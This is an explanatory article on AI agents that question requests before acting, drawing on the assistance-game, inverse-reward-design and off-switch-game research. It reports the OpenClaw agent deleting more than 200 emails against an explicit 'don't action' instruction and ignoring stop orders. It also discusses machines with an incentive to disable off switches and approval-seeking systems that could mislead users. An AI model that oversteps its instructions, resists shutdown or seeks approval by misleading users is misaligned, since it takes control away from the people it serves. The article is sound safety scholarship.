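# AI systems that question a request and ask whether the user wants the outcome

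## What does it mean for an AI system to question a request before acting?

An AI system questions a request when it works out what the request would lead to, notices a result the user may not want, and asks about it before acting. The practice matters most for agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent that misreads a request may have changed something by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot that misreads one produces a bad paragraph the user can ignore.

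The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness also gives the model its tools, manages how much of the earlier conversation the model receives, and passes the model's questions to the user and the user's answers back to the model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user connects an agent to an email account and types "clean up my inbox". This request is underspecified because it leaves open what the user wants and what the agent must not touch.

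The agent first has to interpret the words. Cleaning up might mean deleting messages, archiving them (which takes them out of the inbox but keeps them), sorting them into folders or unsubscribing from newsletters. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, the most common failure among agents given only a single turn was to pick a likely meaning and write the code without asking, for example by taking "clean up" to mean *dropna*, a command that removes rows of data with missing values.

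Suppose the email agent settles on a plan to delete every message older than a year from any sender the user has never answered. It then predicts the plan's effects, which is easy here because it can search the account without deleting anything. The rule matches 6,200 messages. Most are newsletters and advertising, but they also include 212 receipts and a signed lease that a letting agency sent from a no-reply address. The mail service empties its trash after thirty days, after which the user couldn't recover any of these messages.

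The agent then goes beyond ordinary caution by estimating what the user expects to happen and comparing that with its own forecast. Someone who asks for a clean inbox surely expects the newsletters to go, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them. But the user probably hasn't thought about the lease, so the agent asks: "This will also permanently delete 212 receipts and a signed lease. Do you want that?"

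If the user says yes, the agent acts. If the user says no, it revises the plan and forecasts the outcome of the new one. For example, keeping every message with an attachment would save the lease, but it would also keep several hundred advertising brochures. If the user says to leave everything alone, or never replies, the agent stops.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, treats asking a clarifying question before changing any data as the correct first step on an ambiguous task. In 192 of 495 runs on such tasks (38.8%), the agent made a change first. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets a stricter standard that requires more than a question. The agent must halt, produce nothing executable based on a guess, and identify what is unclear or wrong, such as a "Springfield" that could be several cities or a train route across an ocean.

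An AI agent can act without asking even when the user has told it to wait. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out an agent called OpenClaw on her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox the agent deleted more than 200 messages without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it by instant message to stop, and she ended up running to the computer it was on.

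Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that the full inbox was too large for the prompts that had worked in the pilot, and mentions "compaction effects". In compaction, a harness shortens a long conversation so that the model can still process it, and an instruction from the beginning may be lost. If that is what happened, the instruction was vulnerable because "Ask me first" was only a sentence in the model's input and nothing in the harness enforced it.

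### What each kind of question can bring out

An AI system asks a clarifying question to learn what the user meant or to get a fact that the request left out, such as "Should I delete old messages or archive them?" The system can ask before any plan exists and learn things that only the user knows, but the answer can't include what the user doesn't know. A user who doesn't realize that their lease is in an old message can answer "delete them, anything over a year old" honestly and completely, and the system will still delete the lease.

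How useful a question is depends largely on its wording. *ClarEval* also describes agents that noticed a problem but asked only "Can you provide more details?", and the simulated user gave no specific answer. Other agents made up a constraint, such as assuming that the data was already sorted, and carried on.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one specific action, such as "Delete messages 1 to 50?" It is useful because the harness can raise it by rule, whether or not the model detects a problem. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, when the model tries to use a tool that no rule has already allowed or denied, the harness pauses until it receives an answer, however long that takes. The user can approve the action, change it first, reject it with a reason, or approve it and save a rule so that matching actions skip the prompt next time. If a rule had required a prompt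 before deletions, the first deletion in Yue's inbox should have waited for her answer, whatever had happened to her instruction.

A permission prompt shows the user an operation but leaves them to work out its consequences. In the example, the lease might be message 37 in one batch of fifty, and there are 124 batches that all look alike.

An outcome question, like the one about the receipts and the lease, states a predicted result of the plan and asks whether the user wants it. It gives the user information as well as asking for a decision, so it can change the mind of someone who was clear about what they meant. But it can include only results the agent predicted. If the lease arrived as a scanned image with no subject line and the agent's search missed it, the question will mention only the receipts. A user who then says yes may well feel safer than one who was never asked.

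Anthropic's harness has no separate channel for outcome questions. Its documentation describes two occasions when the agent stops, to get permission to use a tool and to ask clarifying questions. The documentation for Qoder, another coding agent, makes the same distinction between approval, which settles whether an operation may run, and clarification, which collects an answer. An agent in Anthropic's harness therefore has to ask an outcome question in one of these two ways. It could use Anthropic's multiple-choice format, which allows one to four questions with two to four options each. It could also include the question in a written plan, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "plan mode" in which it explores the code and asks questions before proposing what to do. This is close to a plan preview, provided the plan describes what will follow as well as what the agent will do.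 The harness also has a feature called "preview", but it shows mock-ups of things like page layouts and colour schemes for the user to choose between.

Usage data are consistent with this. For its 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. Most of the other common stops were for test results or missing passwords. The list has no category for warning the user about an unexpected result, though some of these warnings were probably counted as choices or confirmations.

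OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, comes somewhat closer. It tells the assistant to reason about which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. An agent that followed this would start from the deletion and ask what it was assuming, instead of only looking for vague words in the request. However, OpenAI does not want agents to ask about every gap. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects them to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling side effects, meaning changes outside the goal.

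Questioning a request differs from refusing it because the user still makes the decision. A system that refuses has decided not to do the task, usually because of its developer's rules, and may not change its decision even if the user confirms that they want the outcome. A system can also question a request that it has no reason to refuse, such as "clean up my inbox".

An agent can also fail to question a request by simply not acting on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a case in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replied that some articles "can be cleared" but cleared none of them. This did no harm, but the user never learned that the instruction was ambiguous and could easily give it again. In two related cases, the agent took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and went ahead. Agents can also ask unnecessary questions.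 A Claude Opus model already had the order number it needed but asked for the customer's account ID as well.

### Where the design came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this idea before today's AI agents existed, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. Bostrom's "genie" is a system that carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. One option, he wrote, would be a "genie-with-a-preview", which automatically shows the user the predicted main outcomes of a command and asks for confirmation before proceeding.

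Bostrom discussed the preview in a single paragraph, as part of an argument about whether genies are really safer than sovereigns. He argued that a preview does not settle the question, because a sovereign could have one too. He also wrote that whether and how to use one was "rather less obvious than one might think". He was more critical of a stop button, which he thought works only when the failure is benign, since a genie whose final goal is to complete its command would ignore any later order to halt. (What happened to Yue's inbox suggests that even a benign failure can do damage before the button takes effect.) A preview at least comes before the damage, although a genie with bad motives could presumably falsify it.

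Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, argued in *Superintelligence 15* that previewing an outcome for the user helps only in some cases. The system has to summarise a large and complicated future, so the user will spot a subtle problem only if the system points it out. A preview is therefore useful when the system can identify a feature of the outcome that might bother the user but can't tell whether it would. If the system is wrong about the user's values and can't tell how, she thought, a preview can hardly help.

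Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, set out six levels of how much such a system might need to understand about people. They appear in *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an undated entry on Arbital, a website that explains technical ideas. The entry is about a "Task AGI", a general-purpose AI that carries out limited tasks on command, which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* equates with a genie. Yudkowsky uses the example of an instruction to cure a patient's cancer.

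1. *No understanding of human intentions.* The system may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient. People have to vet every possible impact themselves.
2. *Do What You Don't Know I Dislike.* The system has a general notion of human health and knows that it matters to users. Its plan seals off the blood vessels it cuts, and fewer rounds of questions and answers are necessary before people can accept it.
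3. *Do What You Know I Understood.* The system also has a model of what people believe. It can report where its own forecast differs from what it thinks they expect to happen.
4. *Do What I Know I Mean.* The system has a predictive model of human preferences. After reading a mass of online writing it could guess that the user wants the cancer gone so that the patient will be healthier.
5. *Do What I Don't Know I Mean.* The system notices when some further piece of knowledge might change the user's mind. Unless people trust its model a great deal, Yudkowsky adds, it should warn the user and not act on its guess.
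6. *Extrapolated volition.* The system does what the user, or everyone, would have told it to do with its own level of intelligence, more knowledge and better judgement.

"Do What You Know I Understood" is the clearest early statement of the outcome question. It comes before the level at which the system has a detailed model of preferences. An agent can ask about the lease if it knows that the user will lose it and does not expect to, because the user can then say whether they want to keep it. But most surprises are trivial, and an agent that reported all of them would be unbearable, so it also needs the rough sense of what matters to people that Yudkowsky puts one level down.

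He also saw a reason to prefer flagging over guessing. A system that creates plans from its model of what people mean has a very complicated goal, which is harder to train and more likely to fail. The danger may be smaller if the model only flags problems in plans that another process produced. He recognised that flagging has a weakness too, since users may stop checking a system that is almost always right.

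Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, made checking with the user part of the system's goal. In *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (2023), he argued that it is very hard to build a system that maximises something except when a person tells it to shut down, because the exception works against the goal. He thought that doing what a particular person means by what they say is a coherent goal with no such exception. DWIM stands for "do what I mean", and by 2024 he was using the name "do what I mean and check". In a comment under the post, he said the system should check with the user when the estimated consequences pass a threshold the user has set, or when it has conflicting models of what the user might mean. He would let the system learn a user's likely intentions over time, but would not relax these conditions very much for consequential plans.

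Herd's reasons were mostly practical. Naming one person, or a few, to take instructions from is far simpler than writing down everything that makes human life go well, so the approach avoids the hardest form of the specification problem. It also lets people keep changing their minds. A more capable system should be better at guessing what someone means and at noticing when it is unsure. Herd was unenthusiastic about inferring a person's values from behaviour, which he considered "a very clumsy solution relative to asking the human". He thought such values might also be a terrible target even if a machine inferred them correctly. He acknowledged that his reasons don't explain how to make a system hold the goal its developers intended.

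His threshold and Yudkowsky's reporting rule would not always produce the same questions. If the threshold counted messages, the system would ask before deleting 6,000 newsletters, which the user fully expects, but not before deleting one lease, which the user does not expect.

In the later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd judged the approach harder than he had first thought, though probably still easier than giving a system human values outright. One problem he raised bears directly on checking. A system that puts its latest instruction above everything else has a reason to resist any change to that instruction, including "no, don't do that." His tentative fix was to make accepting future commands the primary goal and the current task secondary. He still thought it worth having a system predict the likely outcomes of major requests before carrying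 them out. He wrote that this would not be foolproof but would be useful in proportion to how well the system can predict.

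## Why is an instruction not enough, and what does asking add?

An instruction covers only a small part of what the person giving it wants. Someone who tells an agent to clean up their inbox also wants to keep their lease, but doesn't think to mention it. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so that achieving it as stated gives the person what they wanted. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described the problem in 1960. Wiener warned that people who can't effectively interfere with a machine need to be certain they have given it the purpose they actually want.

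### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) uses an imaginary device with no mind, the "outcome pump", to illustrate the problem. The pump contains a time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome, and outcomes with a low reset probability become more likely. If the chance of a reset is 99% after heads and 1% after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100.

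In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photo of her and sets the device to be less likely to reset the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky, which satisfies the wish very well because it takes her far from the centre. If the user adds a rule against explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

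Yudkowsky argues that people don't notice how much they have left out of a wish because they never consider the plans they would hate. In his example, a user wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building. Besides wanting her to live, the user cares about her health and state of mind, and would like the family dog to survive too, though not if saving it meant she died. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

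The pump also has a regret button. Every wish includes a near-certain reset if the user presses it, so the pump should avoid outcomes that would upset them enough to do so. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them. The pump only avoids futures in which someone presses the button, and killing the user prevents that as effectively as pleasing them. Asking the user a question could fail in the same way if the system did better when the user answered "yes". In a discussion on Arbital, Yudkowsky worried that a system built to seek approval might find a proposal that would kill people but that they would approve by mistake.

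The story probably exaggerates how readily such a device would produce an explosion. Suppose a rescue by firefighters is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws the mother clear. The pump would then produce the explosion only if the user's settings favoured the greater distance by more than 100,000 to one. Limiting how hard a system pushes towards its stated goal therefore rules out some of the strangest results. This limit wouldn't prevent the loss of the lease, because deleting old mail is an ordinary way to clean an inbox.

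In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note saying that people were misreading the essay. His point was about how much information it takes to describe what a superintelligent machine should want, not that the machine would fail to understand human values. Today's language models can easily explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue someone, which doesn't refute him. But it changes the practical problem, since an agent can fill in much of the common background by itself. The information it lacks is often particular to the user, such as whether they have another copy of the lease.

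*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's true preferences as a function $r^*$ that scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. This function is too complex to write out exactly, so the agent maximises an approximation, $\hat{r}$. The paper also assumes that, given $r^*$, the approximation is independent of the environment. The person writing the approximation may know what they want, but the wording reflects no special knowledge of the world in which the agent will act. The user who typed "clean up my inbox" was in a similar position regarding the lease.

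### What a safe plan requires

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* sets out what must happen between an instruction and a safe action. The system must be able to recognise outcomes that fulfil the task and find a plan that leads to one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

The description of an outcome and the plan for reaching it can fail separately. The user of the outcome pump described the wrong outcome, because moving someone far from the building doesn't necessarily rescue them. *Task identification problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats this mainly as a problem of communication, which is harder if people have to convey the task through labelled examples instead of language. In the inbox example, the agent can easily tell when it has finished, but its plan could have harmful side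 effects.

Asking helps most with verification, because the user only has to judge one plan instead of listing in advance everything they value. Yudkowsky's conclusion about wishes applies to a device that takes a single command and reports nothing back. If the agent mentions the lease, the user can supply the one missing piece of their "entire human morality" when it is needed. According to Arbital, though, building an advanced AI that does limited tasks and can query its user, instead of one that pursues long-term goals on its own, might only turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

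### Treating the instruction as evidence

A system can also infer more from the instruction it already has. Value learning means inferring what people want from their words, choices and corrections. A designer usually gives a robot its goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes applying value learning to this formula. The robot would treat the formula as evidence of what the designer intended, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

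In one example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, so she writes a formula that rewards this. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which the formula doesn't penalise because Alice never considered it. If the robot takes the formula literally, it may drive straight into the lava.

Their method assumes that Alice was more likely to write a formula if it led to good behaviour, by her true standards, on the maps she was thinking of:

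$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the actual weights Alice places on each feature of the terrain, $\tilde{w}$ for the weights she wrote down, and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment. The term $\phi(\xi)$ measures the features along a route $\xi$, and the average is over the routes the robot would take in training if it followed $\tilde{w}$. The number $\beta$ represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the formula she wrote, the probability of each formula she might have meant.

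Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 as possible values for a square of lava. The training maps contained no lava, so all three values would have led to the same behaviour on those maps. Alice's formula is therefore equally good evidence for each, and if the robot gave them equal probability before seeing it, it still does afterwards.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and can take a 10-step route across two squares of lava or a 14-step route around them. If it plans by the average value of lava, which is 0, it takes the shorter route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that planning by the average discards the uncertainty the robot worked to obtain, so they had it plan for the worst case instead. Crossing the lava could then score as low as −30, while the detour scores −14, so the robot goes around.

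The tests used simulated maps on which 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple versions, where it could recognise lava as a separate category. It also avoided lava in a harder version that gave it only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. The method did worse when Alice's formula scored the output of a classifier that sorted each square into one of the known terrains. The robot then had to find a formula based on its raw readings that matched the resulting behaviour, and also work out how uncertain that formula was.

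Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that this caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The robot can work out from the instruction that it doesn't know the value of something, but it can't work out the value itself that way. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, added the questions. In their example, a traveller would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the formula her flight-booking assistant uses to choose flights until it picks the right one, a $7 nonstop, and doesn't realise that she has forgotten to include overnight flights. The assistant can infer from her formula that she prefers that flight to the others on offer, but neither it nor a person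 could infer how she would choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one. So the assistant offers her two formulas, one of which would choose a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant learns that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

The method calculates which question is likely to reveal the most about the true formula and asks that one. In simulations with a million possible formulas, questions chosen this way worked much better than random ones. In a separate test, even random questions with only a few options beat ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. However, the simulated user's answers came from the same model that the method used to interpret them, so the user always had a definite preference and made only the kind of mistakes the model allowed for. Mindermann and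 colleagues thought real people might find some of the questions hard, especially when two formulas differ in many ways at once. They suggested asking about a few features at a time and showing how they affect particular behaviour, which is close to asking about the outcome.

### Making questions part of the plan

An early plan for value learning did not involve asking questions. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the naive version, which was to infer human values from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise them.

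Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that merely watching people is a poor way to learn what they want. A robot that watches someone make coffee efficiently learns little about how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, and a good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

They modelled this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive exactly the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on what each of them does and on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows them down as it observes the person. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or the person to teach, because both score better if they do. (The same group used a related model, the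 off-switch game, to study when a robot would let a person turn it off.)

In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that treats this as an expert's best choice learns that paperclips are worth more, but not how much more. If it started out knowing only that the two values add up to 1, its best estimate for a paperclip is now 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person would do better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less to them than two paperclips but shows the robot that they are almost indifferent. If the robot could ask "Do you care much which I make?", they wouldn't have to give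 up the 0.04.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained the case for assistance games on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. He contrasted them with systems that use one module to work out what people want and another to act on the result. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make it, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A system that has to finish learning before it starts acting can't form this plan, because it has no way to ask a question halfway through.

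Combining learning with planning also helps the robot decide what to ask. Shah imagined a household robot whose only aim is to learn its owner's preferences. It might reasonably ask when they like to have dinner, but it might also ask what colour they would paint their house and where they would hide if aliens came from Mars, because each answer would give it information about $\theta$. A robot that also predicts its own future actions can postpone a question until the answer is likely to affect what it does.

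Asking mainly adds the ability to target the doubt on which the next action depends, whereas passive value learning relies on whatever evidence a person's behaviour happens to provide. The email agent only has to find out whether its user wants to keep this lease, which doesn't require a complete theory of their attitude to paperwork.

A system might try to predict the user's answer instead of asking. In the discussion on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the only advantage of asking people is that it avoids errors in predicting what they would say. He thought most of these errors would be harmless, since even a crude model of a person would predict that they don't want to die. He also thought constant consultation would quickly become impractical. Yudkowsky replied that predicting everything people would consider harmful is probably much harder than avoiding unnecessary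 effects and reporting the large ones, even if the latter approach leads to some needless checks. Christiano's argument seems stronger for preferences that nearly everyone shares than for the lease, because even the best model of people in general can't be used to tell whether this person has a copy in a drawer.

Assistance games describe how an ideal assistant would behave, but such an assistant is hard to build. Shah explained that an exact solution is computationally intractable because the system would have to keep a probability for every goal the person might have and update them all as it watches. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper presents an approximate method for an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A language model may ask good questions without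 reasoning this way, and training it to be helpful won't necessarily make it do so.

### Problems the system doesn't suspect

An agent can ask only about possibilities it has considered. Arbital lists being able to ask the user as an advantage of systems that carry out limited tasks, but only if the system has "successfully identified" the situation as ambiguous. Inverse reward design has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it can't be expected to work well unless the formulas the robot considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one.

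A system can be very uncertain and still ask the wrong questions. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a classifier meant to recognise tanks in photographs. If the photographs with tanks also differ in brightness from the rest, the classifier will probably learn brightness instead, because it is the simpler concept. It may then be unsure where to draw the line between light and dark, and ask the user to label random patterns of intermediate brightness. The user has no way to know that these questions are about brightness. Labelling a picture of a tank in unusual light would show which concept the user meant, but the classifier would ask for that label only if tanks were among the concepts it was considering.

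Shah's way of avoiding pointless questions has a related risk. The robot doesn't ask about aliens because it thinks an invasion is very unlikely. An email agent that thinks a no-reply address is just as unlikely to send anything important won't ask about the lease, and a better theory of when to ask wouldn't correct that mistaken estimate.

### When the user has no settled preference

All of this assumes there is an answer to find. In the 2016 version of the assistance game, $\theta$ never changes and the person knows it from the start. Real people often don't know what they want. Yudkowsky goes on to ask in his essay whether it would be worth saving the mother if this destroyed every copy of a piece by Bach, or if she had a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. Few people could answer at once, and some would probably answer differently the next day.

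People may also be finding out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied this with a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between options, like a row of slot machines, and learns only from the results which pays best. In simulations, an assistant that correctly modelled how the person was learning improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies. An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they wanted, and only made occasional slips, could leave them worse off than having no assistant. It can mistake an experiment for a preference, like a waiter who brings fish every day to someone who ordered it once to find out whether they liked it.

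Preferences can also change during the task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences, $\theta$, to differ in every round. The assistant sees what both players did and how well it turned out, but can't work out how well other actions would have turned out. The paper proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in what it calls the adaptive setting. In this field, "adaptive" usually means that what comes next can depend on what the learner has already done. The person still knows what they want in each round.

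Asking can't recover a preference that doesn't exist yet. *Active Inverse Reward Design* partly allows for this, since its method for choosing questions gives less credit to those the user is likely to be unsure how to answer. But Mindermann and colleagues treated that uncertainty as noise around a fixed goal. A person who has never thought about their old receipts may have no such goal and form a preference only as they read the agent's question. "This will permanently delete 212 receipts" and "This will clear out 212 old receipts you have never replied to" describe the same result, but could easily get different answers. If the user had no view beforehand, no earlier preference can show which answer was the mistake.

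## When is a question worth its cost?

A question interrupts the user and delays the task, and the answer is often "yes". Asking is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the agent's decision, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the interruption and delay. One of the simplest derivations of this value comes from a model of a machine that might not let anyone turn it off.

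### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't finish the job once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would leave the switch alone. In the game, a robot tries to get the best result for a person but doesn't know exactly how much the action it is considering is worth to them. This worth, $U$, is positive if the action would leave the person better off than doing nothing, and negative if it would leave them worse off. The person knows $U$, though they could never have written out all the preferences behind it.

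The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Robot's move | Person would allow the action | Person would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Announce and wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

An agent that announces an action and waits is in effect asking permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the game as a model of any situation where an agent can leave a decision to a person. That includes an email agent that nobody particularly wants to switch off.

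Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait, $\Delta$, is the average payoff from waiting minus the payoff from the better of its other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational person, who allows the action whenever $U$ is zero or more and otherwise switches the robot off. $\Delta$ is then never negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$, $\Delta$ is greater than zero and waiting is strictly the best option.

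The proof is short. If the robot waits, a rational person makes sure the payoff is $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. For every possible value of $U$, this is at least as good as $U$, which the robot would get by acting, and at least as good as 0, which it would get by stopping. It must then be at least as good on average too. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the harm in the cases where $U$ is negative. Compared with stopping, it keeps the benefit in the cases where $U$ is positive. The incentive is the smaller of these two amounts:

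$$\Delta = \min\{\Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0],\;\; \Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\}$$

Waiting helps only if the person's reaction depends on $U$. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, might switch the robot off while it waits. Lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so the robot could never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their reasoning matches a known theorem about information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who decides now must choose the action $a$ that is best on average. Someone who first hears the answer $y$ to a question $q$ can choose the best action for that answer. The value of the question is the difference:

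$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y \Pr(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Free information can't have a negative expected value under Good's assumptions, because a person who learns something can still do what they would have done anyway. Its value is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action, as with Shah's question about hiding from aliens.

Neth retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and her average benefit is then 30, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would want the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40,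 so asking is better only if the interruption reduces Alice's benefit by less than 0.5.

### A worked example

Suppose the email agent has found the lease and thinks there is a 95% chance that the user has another copy or no longer needs one. Deleting the old mail is worth +10 if that is true and −100 if it isn't, because the user would then lose the only copy of a lease they need.

Deleting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, and stopping is worth 0. A user who always answers correctly would allow the deletion in the good cases and block it in the bad ones, so asking is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Asking therefore adds at most 5 over deleting at once, and the agent should ask if interrupting the user loses less value than that.

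Real users miss things. Suppose the user approves every good action but blocks only a share $r$ of the bad ones, known as the catch rate, and the interruption costs $c$. Asking is then worth

$$9.5 - 5(1-r) - c = 4.5 + 5r - c$$

and the gain over deleting at once is $5r - c$. If the interruption costs 1, the question pays for itself only if the user would catch more than a fifth of the bad actions. If they approve everything without reading it, $r$ is 0 and the question achieves nothing. The theory can't supply $r$, which has to come from measuring how real users behave.

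Users can also block actions they would have wanted. Wängberg and colleagues give a general formula with separate probabilities for judging good and bad actions correctly. In the inbox example, a user who wrongly blocks a share $f$ of the good actions reduces the gain by $9.5f$, to $5r - 9.5f - c$. If the user answered by tossing a coin, the agent would do 2.25 worse than if it had deleted the mail without asking, even with $c = 0$.

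### What raises or lowers the value

The table shows how changing one number affects the example, assuming the user always answers correctly. The last column compares asking with the better of acting and stopping, before subtracting the cost of the interruption.

| | Act at once | Ask | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 1% chance of harm | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
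| 9% chance of harm | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9 |
| 50% chance of harm | −45 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm of 1,000 instead of 100 | −40.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harm of 10 instead of 100 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

A question can be worth asking even when an error is unlikely, because the gain depends on the probability of error multiplied by the loss. If a wrong deletion would mean a loss of 100, an agent that is 99% sure the deletion is harmless gains 1 by asking, so it should ask if the interruption is a loss of only 0.5. If the possible loss were 1,000, the agent should ask even if it were 99.9% sure. An agent that is wrong once in a thousand times is reliable enough to sort newsletters without asking, but not to delete the only copy of something important.

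More doubt makes asking more valuable only up to a point. Asking is most valuable when acting and stopping look equally good, which in this example is at a one in eleven chance of harm. Above that, the agent wouldn't act without permission anyway, so asking no longer prevents harm. It helps by letting the agent go ahead when the action is fine.

When the possible loss is 1,000, asking can be worthwhile even though it makes harm more likely than stopping would. An agent that couldn't ask would leave the mail alone and do no harm. If it can ask a user who catches 90% of bad actions, asking is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so it should ask. But there is then a 0.5% chance that the user approves the deletion and loses the lease. If the user catches less than 81% of bad actions, the agent should stop without asking.

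The delay a question causes also depends on whether the user is there to answer it. A question that takes two seconds to answer might barely delay the work while the user is watching, but it could waste a whole night if the user has gone to bed and the harness pauses until they reply.

### When the agent can't undo a mistake

A mistake that the user can reverse does less harm, so an assistant has less reason to ask first. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and being corrected later. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When its answer was final, the assistant using a small language model did best with about 5.6 questions per conversation. When the user could correct it afterwards, it got similar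 results with 3.6 questions and corrections combined. The other methods tested with the same model didn't cut back in this way.

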